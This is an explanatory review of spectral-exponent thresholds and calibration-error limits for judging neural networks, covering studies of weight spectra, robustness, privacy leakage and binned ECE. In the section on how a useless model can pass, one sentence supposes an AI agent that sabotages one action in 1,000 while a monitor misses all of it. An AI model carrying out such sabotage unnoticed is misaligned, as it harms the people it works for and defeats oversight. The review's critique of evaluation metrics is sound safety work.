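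In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) looked for power laws in image-recognition networks and mostly didn't find them. If a tail is not a power law, its slope changes along its length, so α depends on which part of the tail the analyst fits.

They first used the Hill estimator, which measures the slope of the tail at each point. A true power law gives a flat line, but most of the networks showed no flat stretch. A layer of VGG19 came closest, though its slope corresponded to an α of about 2 for moderately large eigenvalues and about 3 for the largest. This appears to be the layer that Martin and Hinrichs use to illustrate a good power-law fit.

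Thamm and colleagues then formally tested whether each tail follows a power law. They fitted a power law to the tail, generated 2,500 artificial datasets from the fitted law, and checked how often these deviated from their own best fits at least as much as the real eigenvalues did. They rejected the power law if that happened less than 5% of the time (a p-value below 0.05), or if a truncated power law, which eventually drops off exponentially, fitted significantly better.

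| Layer | Fitted α | p-value | Power law rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP1024, second dense layer | 2.51 | 0.0019 | Yes |
| miniAlexNet, second convolutional layer | 2.14 | 0.96 | No |
| AlexNet, first dense layer | 2.29 | 0.0004 | Yes |
| AlexNet, second dense layer | 2.25 | 0.0004 | Yes |
| AlexNet, third dense layer | 3.02 | 0.999 | No |
| VGG19, first dense layer | 2.27 | 0.0011 | Yes |
| VGG19, second dense layer | 2.19 | 0.0007 | Yes |
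| VGG19, third dense layer | 2.07 | 0.059 | Yes, a truncated power law fits better |

The tests rejected a power law in six of the eight layers, even though every fitted α was between 2 and 6. A value in the healthy range therefore doesn't show that the tail follows a power law. Thamm and colleagues conclude that α is a heuristic for comparing spectra rather than a real property of the tail.

Martin and Hinrichs reply in a footnote that researchers are likely to miss a power law if they don't estimate α and the tail's starting point together. That may be a fair objection to the Hill plots, which don't select a starting point, but it doesn't seem to apply to the p-values used to reject the power laws. Thamm and colleagues calculated those with the same Clauset method and software package as WeightWatcher. The method estimates α and the starting point together, and they list a separately fitted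 starting point for each layer.

A better defence is that eight layers from four image networks are a small sample, and none came from a language model. Another is that, with hundreds of eigenvalues or more, a strict test can reject a power law because of deviations too small to matter in practice.

Supporters of the theory already accept that real tails often deviate from a plain power law. Martin and Hinrichs say that a truncated power law sometimes fits better because real matrices are finite. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney also note in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) that truncated fits can be more informative. But a truncated fit estimates a different exponent along with the cut-off, so a threshold of 2 for a plain power law can't simply be applied to it.

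The two sides agree on much. Thamm and colleagues found that most of a trained weight matrix is statistically indistinguishable from noise, and that the learned information seems to be concentrated in the largest singular values.

They also trained versions of one small network in which the weights moved by different amounts. The version whose weights barely moved kept a spectrum almost identical to noise but still classified 50.4% of test images correctly. A typical version reached 55.2%, and one whose weights moved further, producing more large singular values, reached 52.7%. These single comparisons on one task are consistent with the idea that a spectrum can have too much or too little structure, but they don't show that the right balance is at an α of 2.

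### An optimum from Bayesian statistics

In October 2026, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney, derived a best value for the heaviness of a spectrum without assuming a pure power law. Their paper, *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, starts from the marginal likelihood, a standard Bayesian measure of how good a model is. The marginal likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the training data, averaged over all the weights considered plausible before seeing the data. This average penalises a model that fits the data only at a few settings of its weights. The negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood is called the free energy, and lower is better.

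Calculating the free energy normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues show that the final layer's weights are enough if the network fits its training data exactly and its final-layer weights are the smallest that can do so. After dropping terms that are the same for all models trained on the same data, they get

F = ½ × [c × (mean of λ_i) − (mean of ln λ_i) + ln(2π/c)].

Here the λ_i are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, and c reflects how small the weights were expected to be before training. The first term penalises large weights, and the second penalises eigenvalues close to zero.

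To see how heavy tails affect F, Wilson and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues follow a distribution from the 2025 paper by Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney. Its tail is a power of λ multiplied by e^(−bλ), and a second parameter, κ, also affects its shape. They define heaviness as h = κ/b. Let r be the matrix's short side divided by its long side. If the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero and κ is held fixed, the part of F that depends on h is

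c × h/(4r) − ½ ln h,

which is lowest when h = 2r/c.

This optimum doesn't correspond to an α of 2. It varies with the shape of the matrix and with c, so it isn't the same for all layers. It also concerns the size of the weights. Under this distribution the mean eigenvalue is h/(2r), so h is optimal when the mean eigenvalue equals 1/c. Doubling every weight multiplies h by 4 but leaves α unchanged.

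Wilson and colleagues point out that if heaviness is rescaled to c × h/r, its best value is 2, which they connect with the healthy range in Martin and Mahoney's theory. They also give another rescaling, c × h/(2r), whose best value is 1, so the 2 depends on how heaviness is scaled.

The result also complicates the idea that heavier tails are better. Once h is at its optimum, increasing κ lowers the free energy further, and in the limit the spectrum becomes the Marchenko–Pastur distribution of pure noise. A network with random weights can't fit complex training data, so a trained network can't reach that limit. Wilson and colleagues interpret this to mean that, among the weights that do fit the data, those with spectra closest to noise have the lowest free energy.

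Vision and language models behaved differently in their experiments. They trained ResNet50, an image-recognition network, on two sets of small images for 200 passes through the data. During training, κ stayed roughly constant while h fell past its optimum, and the error on test images was lowest when h crossed that value. In two language models, Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, h reached its optimum early and stayed close to it, and further improvement came as κ rose. A threshold on h might therefore detect overfitting in the vision network, but it would be almost useless for tracking the language models' progress.

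Even for vision networks, the result is weaker than it looks, because Wilson and colleagues set c so that 1/c equalled the mean eigenvalue at the point in training where test error was lowest. Since h is at its optimum exactly when the mean eigenvalue equals 1/c, the crossing had to occur there. When they instead recalculated c from the current weights throughout training, the free energy tracked the vision networks' test error very poorly, though it still worked for the language models. They leave predicting c in advance to future work, and until someone can do this, nobody can use h to decide when to stop training.

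Their comparisons between finished models avoid this problem because c comes from each model's own weights. Lower free energy went with higher accuracy among image networks, with a rank correlation of −0.71. The correlation was −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. The relationship disappeared in vision transformers and in networks that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) just before the final layer.

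α did worse by itself. If a lower α indicated a better model, its correlation with accuracy would be negative, but among the same image networks it was +0.58. Wilson and colleagues also re-examined older networks that Martin, Mahoney and a colleague had used in 2021 to argue that spectral metrics predict accuracy, and found a correlation of +0.54 for α. The metric that had worked on those networks was α multiplied by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, which had a correlation of −0.87. On the newer set, its correlation was +0.53, so higher values went with better models.

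## Do spectral thresholds keep their meaning across architectures?

Spectral thresholds mostly don't keep their meaning across architectures. The spectral exponent α changes with the shape of a weight matrix, and a lower α goes with better performance in some kinds of network and worse performance in others. Comparisons between similar networks are more reliable. Nobody seems to have measured the error rates of the threshold at α = 2, but existing studies have tested whether the same α means the same thing in different networks, which a universal threshold requires.

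### Matrix shape

*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that shape alone can make a layer look undertrained. The Marchenko–Pastur noise curve gets narrower as a matrix gets longer and thinner. If the noise has variance 1, the eigenvalues run from 0 to 4 for a large square matrix, but only from 0.31 to 2.08 for one with the proportions 512 × 100. The narrower range makes the tail fall more steeply, which raises α. Fitting α to the larger half of the eigenvalues on this curve gives about 2.1 for the square matrix and about 3.8 for the long one, though both matrices are pure noise.

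Real networks contain layers like this, such as the 512 × 100 final layer of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, when it sorts images into 100 categories. Hu and colleagues fitted α to final layers of that shape in two trained networks and got higher values than well-trained layers usually have. They attribute this to the method rather than the layers. Trained networks can't settle the matter, because nobody knows independently how well trained their layers are. In an untrained network, every layer holds random numbers and should get the same α, so differences between them would point to the method. In untrained versions of two networks, the usual method gave some layers much higher values than others, and the final layer's α rose as the researchers made the network wider.

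Their remedy is to slide a window of fixed proportions, usually square, across each matrix, compute the eigenvalues of every submatrix it selects, pool them, and fit α to the pooled set. On the untrained networks, this gave nearly the same α for every layer.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the corrected α is more useful in practice. AlphaPruning, an existing method for shrinking language models, deletes a larger share of the weights from layers with a high α, on the theory that those layers have learned less. When the researchers used it to delete 80% of LLaMA-7B's weights, correcting α lowered the pruned model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, from 96.02 to 79.42.

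That result, 79.42, was the best from 16 combinations of window size and number of windows. The worst was 99.23, and two of the 16 did worse than the uncorrected method. When the researchers deleted only 70% of the weights, the perplexities were 18.66 and 18.53, a smaller difference than the variation between runs. On the newer LLaMA-3.1-8B, the correction made results worse in four of eight comparisons. The correction probably helps on average, but by less than it did in the 79.42 result.

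Engineers seem to have already run into this problem. TempBalance, a training method, gives a higher learning rate to layers with a high α. Its users normally exempt the first and last layers and other layers with few eigenvalues. When Hu and colleagues removed that exemption, the accuracy of one network fell from 74.19% to 73.22%. When they used the corrected α, accuracy stayed stable or improved even without the exemption.

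Even with this correction, the thresholds of 2 and 6 no longer apply, because they were set for whole matrices and windowing changes the measured value. Unlike WeightWatcher, Hu and colleagues use a fitting method in which the analyst chooses how many eigenvalues count as the tail. The calculation above shows that such a method can give a square matrix of pure noise an α of 2.1, close to the supposed ideal. Pruning only compares layers within one network, so it doesn't need an absolute threshold, but anyone who wanted one would have to set a new one.

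### Training past the point of success

Correcting for shape can't help if the meaning of α also depends on what a network is learning. Prakash and Martin tested whether it does by training two small networks far beyond the usual stopping point. One, a three-layer network, learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 images. The other, a transformer (the architecture behind most language models), learned addition modulo 113, which gives the remainder after dividing a sum by 113.

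Both networks showed "grokking", in which a network fits its training data perfectly long before it does well on new examples. With further training, both got much worse on new examples while still fitting the training data perfectly. Test accuracy ended at about 50% for digits and 68% for addition, whereas guessing would get about 10% and 1%, so Prakash and Martin overstate the decline when they describe it as a collapse back to chance.

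| | Before generalizing | At its best | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network: average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Digit network: α of first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Digit network: α of second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Addition network: test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Addition network: average α | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| Addition network: layers with α below 2 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

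The digit network partly supports the theory, since α was well below 2 when it collapsed. But α averaged 2.9, not 2, when the network was at its best. In a second version with smaller starting weights, α averaged 2.68 in the best phase and 1.36 after the collapse. Anyone who kept training until the average reached 2 would have stopped too late. Prakash and Martin call α an early warning, but they also report that it fell below 2 just after test accuracy had dropped.

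In the addition network, the average α at the best point was 2.02, almost exactly what the theory predicts. But the threshold gives backwards results when applied to individual layers. It flags half the layers when the network is 97% accurate and none after the collapse, when all eight fall in the supposedly healthy range of 2 to 6. In one run, the α of the layer that encodes the input numbers rose to 3.14 after the collapse. The average α after the collapse was 3.89, close to the 4.10 measured before the network had learned to generalize, so α barely distinguishes a network that hasn't yet generalized from one that has collapsed.

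Prakash and Martin explain the rise by arguing that the addition network overfits in every phase, because a power law fits its whole spectrum rather than just the tail. They add that correlation traps, the unusually large eigenvalues that remain after shuffling, distort the fit after the collapse. The effect of the traps is plausible, but overfitting in every phase is hard to reconcile with the network's 97% accuracy on sums it had never seen. If α can fall below 2 when one network collapses and rise above 2 when another does, users have to know which kind of network they have before they can interpret α.

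The traps were a better signal. Neither network had any before its collapse, and afterwards the addition network averaged almost five per layer. Prakash and Martin therefore treat traps as their main evidence and α as secondary. But the digit network also developed traps when they trained it with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and its test accuracy then fell only slightly. A count of traps would therefore need its own threshold, and two toy tasks are not enough to set one.

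The paper is inconsistent about how firm the limit is. It calls 2 a "theoretically established universal cutoff", but its limitations section says that an α near 2 doesn't guarantee the best performance, and that very well-trained models can have layers far above 2 for reasons nobody fully understands. Given these exceptions, crossing 2 might justify a closer look at a layer, but it can't show that the layer has overfitted.

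### The warning about gpt-oss

Prakash and Martin nevertheless apply the threshold to OpenAI's open-weight language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They report unusually many layers with an α below 2, along with correlation traps, and suggest that these may hurt performance "in unpredictable ways". Their evidence is a histogram of α values. They didn't test whether either model performs worse than it should.

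The models look unusual, since Martin and Hinrichs found that the best open models rarely have a layer below 2. But an unusual layer may not be faulty, because half of the addition network's layers were below 2 when it performed best. Almost any result would also fit a prediction of unpredictable harm.

Researchers could first refit α using other starting points for the tail and windows of fixed proportions, which would take little compute. If most of the flagged layers moved above 2, the warning would probably be an artefact of measurement. If they stayed below 2, researchers could test for overfitting by comparing the gpt-oss models' performance on newly written questions with their performance on equally hard ones that were available during training. Overfitted models should do worse on the new questions, and the gap should be larger than in models of similar ability with few flagged layers.

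Even that comparison would leave other explanations open, because models from different developers differ in many ways. Changing the weights would be a more convincing test. Researchers could shrink the largest eigenvalues in the flagged layers of one copy of a model, then make a change of the same size in unflagged layers of another copy. If only the first change improved performance on new material, the flags would be identifying a real problem in those layers.

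### Networks of different depths

*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) had already found that the relationship between α and network quality can reverse when networks of different depths are pooled. It studied about 150 image-recognition networks from a competition to predict how well networks handle new data. The organisers had grouped the networks by depth (the number of layers), and only training settings such as batch size varied within each group. In every group, better networks had a lower average α. But in one of the contest's two tasks, which used 54 networks that read house numbers, better networks had a higher average α when all the depths were pooled.

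This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two shallow networks have an average α of 2.5 and 3.0 and score 91% and 90%, while two deeper ones have 3.5 and 4.0 and score 95% and 94%. At each depth, the network with the lower α scores higher. But a rule that accepts only networks with an average α below 3.2 would reject both deeper networks, even though they score higher than the shallow ones.

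These networks did the same task with the same type of layer, yet a difference in depth was enough to reverse the trend, which is a problem for a universal threshold. Martin and Mahoney conclude that researchers need to go beyond "one-size-fits-all metrics". They were criticising rival metrics based on the size of the weights, but a single limit on α has the same weakness. Mixing networks with different architectures may also help explain why Wilson and colleagues found that a higher α went with better accuracy across a varied set of image networks.

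### 116 models in 15 groups

In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, asking whether a model's spectrum predicts its robustness, meaning how well it keeps its accuracy when the kind of data changes. For each of 116 models, they froze the weights, trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations of one kind of data, and measured how much accuracy fell on another kind. For most of the image models, they trained the classifier on ordinary photographs and tested it on very noisy ones.

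They sorted the models into 15 groups by architecture and training objective. The groups also reflect data type, since text, protein and time-series models with the same architecture and objective are in separate groups. For each group, they chose a spectral statistic and calculated the rank correlation between that statistic and the models' lost accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means no relationship.

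| Predictor | Mean correlation, ignoring sign |
|---|---|
| Best single statistic for all 116 models pooled | 0.245 |
| Best statistic for each training objective (4 groups) | 0.478 |
| Best statistic for each architecture (8 groups) | 0.745 |
| Chosen statistic for each architecture and objective (15 groups) | 0.824 |
| WeightWatcher's average α in all 15 groups | 0.448 |
| Number of parameters in all 15 groups | 0.686 |

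Average α did worse than a model's parameter count. The mean also hides changes in the sign of the correlation. In the next table, a positive correlation means that models with a higher α lost more accuracy, as expected if a lower α indicates a better model. Most of these values are approximate because they come from an earlier version of the analysis that used slightly different lists of models.

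| Group | Models in group | Correlation of average α with lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba (text) | 5 | +1.00 |
| Chronos and similar models (time series) | 8 | +0.46 |
| GPT-2, Pythia and GPT-Neo (text) | 16 | −0.03 |
| BERT and its relatives (text) | 10 | −0.71 |
| Vision transformers trained on labelled images | 7 | −0.85 |
| Mamba-2 (text) | 5 | −1.00 |

In eight of the 15 groups, the correlation between α and fragility was at least 0.6 in size, whether positive or negative. It was negative in seven of those eight, so models with a lower α tended to be more fragile. Mamba and Mamba-2, successive versions of one design, gave opposite results on the same test. In the largest group, α had essentially no relationship with robustness.

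The theory behind α concerns performance on data like the training data, so these results don't refute it. But someone concerned with safety is likely to care how a model performs when conditions change, and for that purpose, preferring models with lower α would often mean choosing the wrong one.

The study's positive claim, that the right statistic works well within each group, has weaker support. Bae and colleagues chose each group's statistic and its direction using the same results they then tried to predict, and four of the groups have only five models. With five models and ten independent statistics that have nothing to do with robustness, there is about a 76% chance that at least one would have a rank correlation with robustness of at least 0.8 in either direction. The true risk is lower because the real statistics overlap and theory narrowed the choice in some groups. Still, Bae and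 colleagues acknowledge that their p-values don't correct for this selection.

Finer grouping also creates more opportunities to choose, so the rise from 0.745 to 0.824 might appear even if the extra divisions meant nothing. The pooled figure of 0.245 compares accuracy losses on unrelated tests, such as noisy photographs and protein measurements, so some of its weakness probably comes from the tests rather than the spectra.

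The result also depends on which models are included. Bae and colleagues excluded at least four for breaking the pattern in their group, including DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that was more robust than its statistic implied. On one audio test, the correlation was 0.88 for five related models, 0.75 after adding one with a different training objective, and 0.49 for a wider set of 13. The paper presents this drop as evidence that the groups have the right boundaries. For someone with a new model, it means that a plausible mistake about its group could make the prediction useless.

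The study's best evidence comes from predictions the researchers recorded before testing new families of models. The predicted direction was right in all three completed cases. Two compared only a pair of models, so a random guess would have had a 50% chance of getting each one right. The third covered 11 models of electrical brain activity and gave a correlation of 0.82, but the 11 don't include LUNA-base, a model that contradicted the prediction.

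One of the pairs shows why a threshold is harder to transfer than a ranking. Bae and colleagues correctly predicted that AMPLIFY-350M, the larger of two protein models, would be more robust than the smaller one. But when they used older protein models to predict the size of its loss, they estimated about 53 percentage points. The actual loss was 13 points, the smallest in the combined set, so a threshold set on the older models would have rejected the most robust model. Bae and colleagues attribute the error to differences in design, including how the newer models represent positions in a sequence.

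The paper says that its method ranks models within a group and doesn't predict their accuracy. For a new domain, it recommends finding the direction from at least four reference models. Four seems too few for any decision that matters, because small groups easily produce strong correlations.

### Predicting privacy leaks

*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, from September 2026, applies spectral metrics more directly to safety by using them to predict how much a model reveals about its training data. The idea is reasonable, because a model that has memorised its training examples tends to respond to them differently from new ones, and an attacker can use the difference to work out whose records the developer used. A spectral test would also be convenient for an auditor who has a model's weights but not the private data.

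However, the paper's healthy range for well-trained models, an α of 2 to 4, shouldn't also be used as a privacy limit. After its collapse, the addition network had an average α of 3.89, so an auditor who relied on the range would have passed it. Yet there was a gap of 32 percentage points between the network's accuracy on training data and on new data, and a gap like that helps an attacker tell training data from new data.

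A privacy threshold would need its own calibration, using simulated attacks on models with the same architecture and similar training data. Until then, an auditor could reasonably use α to decide which of several similar models to attack first. Using α to pass a model without attacking it is much riskier, because a mistaken pass harms the people whose records the model exposes.

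## Can a limit on calibration error certify a model's confidence?

A limit on calibration error can't certify a model's confidence by itself. A perfectly calibrated model can fail a 5% limit because the test is too small, and a model that provides no useful information can pass it. Evaluators compute calibration error from a model's answers, not its weights, so it avoids one weakness of the spectral exponent. But it still depends on the test data, how the evaluator groups the answers, and how common the predicted event is.

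### How evaluators compute it

Few test sets contain enough predictions at exactly 83.2% confidence to check whether 83.2% of them are right, so evaluators sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error is then

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n is the number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, and the sum covers all the bins. Some evaluators use bins of equal width (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), while others put the same number of predictions in each.

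Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 95% and gets 54 of them right (90%). It gives the other 40 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 28 right (70%). With these two groups as bins, ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, which fails a limit of 0.05. If the evaluator puts all 100 answers in one bin, the average confidence is 81% and the accuracy is 82%, so ECE drops to 0.01 and the same answers pass. The model is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, and the two errors mostly cancel when the groups share a bin.

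### Where the limits come from

Published limits on calibration error can differ by a factor of ten. *ABCD* (2024), which presents a neural network for risk assessment, calls an error below 0.01 good. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, allows an ECE of up to 0.10 when a kidney-disease model moves to new patients, and uses 0.05 to limit both the change in ECE after the move and the difference between patient groups. Eniolade chose these numbers before the analysis but doesn't derive them. A model with an ECE of 0.05 on new patients would be well within Eniolade's 0.10 limit, though its error would be five times the *ABCD* threshold.

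Medical guidance puts less weight on a single number. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends a calibration plot with confidence intervals, because a summary figure does not show whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk. Calzone, a software package in the US FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, computes expected calibration error (ECE) with a confidence interval, but the catalogue entry gives no passing threshold. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) reports ECE only descriptively because its test set is small.

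The effect of miscalibration on decisions could justify a limit. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, study someone who acts whenever a forecast reaches a threshold τ. They assign a loss of τ to acting needlessly and 1 − τ to failing to act, which makes τ the right threshold for a calibrated forecast. The average loss from treating the forecasts as calibrated then exceeds the lowest loss achievable with the same forecasts by at most the ECE.

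Whether 0.05 is a small loss depends on how common the event is. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and a model tells every patient that their risk is 6%. Its ECE is 0.05, which is right at the limit. A doctor who operates when the risk is at least 6% will operate on everybody, with an average loss of 0.06 × 0.99, or about 0.059, from unnecessary operations. Operating on nobody would give an average loss of 0.94 × 0.01, or about 0.009, from untreated disease. Following the model therefore leads to over six times the loss of never operating.

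### How a perfect model can fail

Using too few bins can hide real errors, but using too many creates false ones. A small bin contains few predictions, so its accuracy will differ from the model's confidence by luck. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so lucky and unlucky bins add up instead of cancelling. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected result is roughly

√(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)B / n),

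where p is the model's accuracy, B is the number of bins and n is the number of predictions, divided equally among the bins. The second square root is the standard deviation of the accuracy in one bin. The factor √(2/π), about 0.8, converts it to an average absolute gap. For a perfect model with 80% accuracy, the formula gives these values.

| Test predictions | ECE with 10 bins | ECE with 15 bins | ECE with 50 bins |
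|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.023 |

With 500 predictions and the commonly used 15 bins, this perfectly calibrated model would fail a 5% limit about two times in three. It would need about 1,100 predictions to have a 95% chance of passing. The formula assumes that every prediction is equally likely to be right, and the bias is smaller when confidence varies. For example, if half the predictions are near 99% and half near 61%, the expected ECE on 500 predictions is about 0.041 instead of 0.055.

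Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias of binned expected calibration error (ECE) by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. They copied the patterns of confidence from ten trained image networks. Binned ECE could be too high or too low, and it was most biased for perfectly calibrated models, so the remaining error is harder to measure as a model's calibration improves.

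Their alternative keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It was less biased than the standard method, and it changed which technique for correcting confidence ranked best for three of the ten networks. It assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which is plausible for most trained models but not guaranteed.

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, worry more that analysts can choose the bins. They say this makes it possible to "fudge results", deliberately or not, and that this is a particular problem for regulators who want a universal standard. In the table above, a developer with 500 test predictions could bring a typical result under 5% just by switching from 15 bins to 10.

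One proposed metric needs no bins. The evaluator sorts the predictions by confidence, then keeps a running total of outcome minus confidence, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The metric is the distance between the highest and lowest points of this total, divided by the number of predictions. In the 100-question example, the total after this division climbs to about 0.04 over the less confident answers and falls back to 0.01 over the more confident ones, so the metric is about 0.04. The model that had an ECE of 0.07 would pass a 5% limit on this metric, so anyone who switches to it needs a new limit. Luck still affects the result, since a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy would average about 0.029 on 500 predictions.

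Testing for statistical significance doesn't solve the problem. Van Calster and colleagues point out that people wrongly treat a non-significant result from a small sample as proof of good calibration, while a very large sample can make a trivial error significant. Evaluators would do better to report a confidence interval for the error and require the whole interval to lie below the limit. A model tested on too small a sample would then go uncertified, but it wouldn't be judged badly calibrated.

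### How a useless model can pass

If 30% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 30% risk has zero calibration error, but it can't help a doctor decide whom to treat. Rossellini and colleagues use this fact in a procedure that guarantees low calibration error. It tests a trained model on fresh data and, if the model fails, replaces it with a constant forecast equal to the average outcome. The guarantee is valid, but a hospital could end up with the constant, which doesn't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

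A model that is usually right can also pass a limit on calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a model that is right 96% of the time and assigns 99% confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0.03, even though its confidence is just as high when it is wrong.

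Rare dangers are an even bigger problem for safety work. Suppose one in every 1,000 actions by an AI agent is sabotage, and a monitor gives every action a zero probability of sabotage. The monitor's ECE is 0.001, so it would pass even the strictest limit mentioned above without catching any sabotage.

A limit on ECE can also reject a useful model. Van Calster and colleagues examine ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 new patients. There were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. The average predicted risk was about 39%, while the true rate was 49%, so ECE must be at least 0.09.

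A model's net benefit is the share of patients it correctly flags minus a penalty for those it wrongly flags. The penalty depends on how bad a needless operation is compared with a missed cancer. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than giving advanced surgery to everyone or to no one at every decision threshold from 5% to 40%, although the advantage was small at the commonly recommended threshold of 10% (0.44, compared with about 0.43 for operating on everyone). A 5% limit on ECE would have ruled the model out despite this benefit.

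### Does a passing score carry over?

Earlier claims about which networks are well calibrated have become outdated. Research in 2017 found modern networks were poorly calibrated and larger ones tended to be worse. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that this was no longer a general trend. Two newer designs, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks.

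Architecture probably accounts for much of the difference, because model size and training data didn't explain it. In one older type of network, ECE was 0.0185 after pretraining on 1.3 million images and also after pretraining on 300 million. Both were measured after temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. This makes all of the model's predictions more confident or all of them less confident, without changing its answers.

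The number of bins can reverse a comparison between models. Minderer and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of one family of networks on about 40,000 images. The more accurate networks had higher ECE with 15 bins but lower ECE with 5,000. Random variation raises ECE more for less accurate models, and with only eight images in each bin, it outweighed the real differences in calibration.

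The model with the lowest ECE is also not always the best one. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks that could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, while the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network incurred a lower total penalty unless the networks declined over 70% of the time.

*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether good calibration on one dataset predicts good calibration on another. The study compared about 39,000 network designs, each trained separately on three image datasets, for a total of 117,702 networks. The designs with the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of small photographs, did not reliably have the lowest ECE on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, calibration on CIFAR-10 was negatively correlated with calibration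 on a reduced version of the larger ImageNet dataset.

The networks' rankings before and after temperature scaling also had almost no correlation, so a limit applied before this correction will select different models from one applied afterwards. Tao and colleagues found, however, that ECE ranked networks much as most other calibration metrics did when the dataset stayed the same, which supports using it to compare similar models on a shared test.

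These studies cover image classifiers, and Tao and colleagues caution against applying their results to other tasks. With a language model, the evaluator must also choose how to measure confidence. It could be the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, the percentage it gives when asked, or how often it repeats the answer over several attempts. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and these three measures average 84%, 92% and 78%. Its ECE must then be at least 0.04, 0.12 and 0.02 respectively, so it would fail a limit of 0.05 on the second measure but could pass on the other two.

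A calibration result for one version of a language model may not hold for the next. Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, can change a model's confidence even when its answers stay the same, as temperature scaling does on purpose. Letting a model reason at length before answering can change both its accuracy and its confidence. An evaluator would need to test the released version, using the same reasoning settings and asking questions the same way as its users will.

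A different mix of cases can turn a pass into a failure, even when the model and method stay the same. *PaperScorer* (2026) presents text models that predict whether a research paper will be accepted. On two test sets in which half the papers were accepted, the models' uncorrected probabilities had an ECE of 0.027 and 0.043, so both results would pass a 5% limit. At realistic acceptance rates, those probabilities were too high and ECE rose to 0.13–0.15.

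An evaluator who knows the new acceptance rate can easily correct the model's probabilities by converting each one to odds and multiplying by the odds of acceptance. If a conference accepts 30% of papers, those odds are 0.3/0.7, so a paper that the model rated at 70% has a 50% chance of acceptance. Evaluators can't make this correction for many AI risks because nobody knows the real rate.

### Can a calibration metric be both testable and useful?

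Some of ECE's problems are more fundamental than the choice of bins. Rossellini and colleagues want a metric to be testable, meaning an evaluator can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, and actionable, meaning a low value guarantees good decisions. The exact version of ECE, which compares confidence and accuracy at every confidence level without bins, is actionable but not testable.

Expected calibration error (ECE) isn't testable because many models give almost every case a slightly different confidence. If only one patient gets a forecast of 73.12%, the evaluator sees only one outcome, which isn't enough to tell whether the forecast was right. More data doesn't help if each new patient also gets a new value. Rossellini and colleagues prove that any method guaranteeing low ECE for all kinds of data must usually produce a model that reuses a limited set of confidence values. Binning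 avoids the problem by treating nearby values as equal, but it measures the calibration of the rounded forecasts.

Another metric, distance from calibration, measures how far a model's forecasts are from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated model. It is testable, but a model with a low value can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose an event happens 75% of the time, and a model gives it a probability of 74.9% whenever it is going to happen and 75.1% whenever it isn't. These forecasts are only 0.1 percentage points from a constant 75%, which is perfectly calibrated, but someone who acts only when the forecast is at least 75% will be wrong every time. The problem does show up in the model's ECE, which is about 0.376.

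Rossellini and colleagues propose a compromise called cutoff calibration error, the largest total gap between outcomes and forecasts over any continuous range of confidence. Evaluators estimate it with the same running total that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues use. If the error is δ, the loss from acting on the forecasts is at most 2δ greater than the loss from the best rule that acts only above some threshold. The comparison excludes rules that don't follow a single threshold, such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

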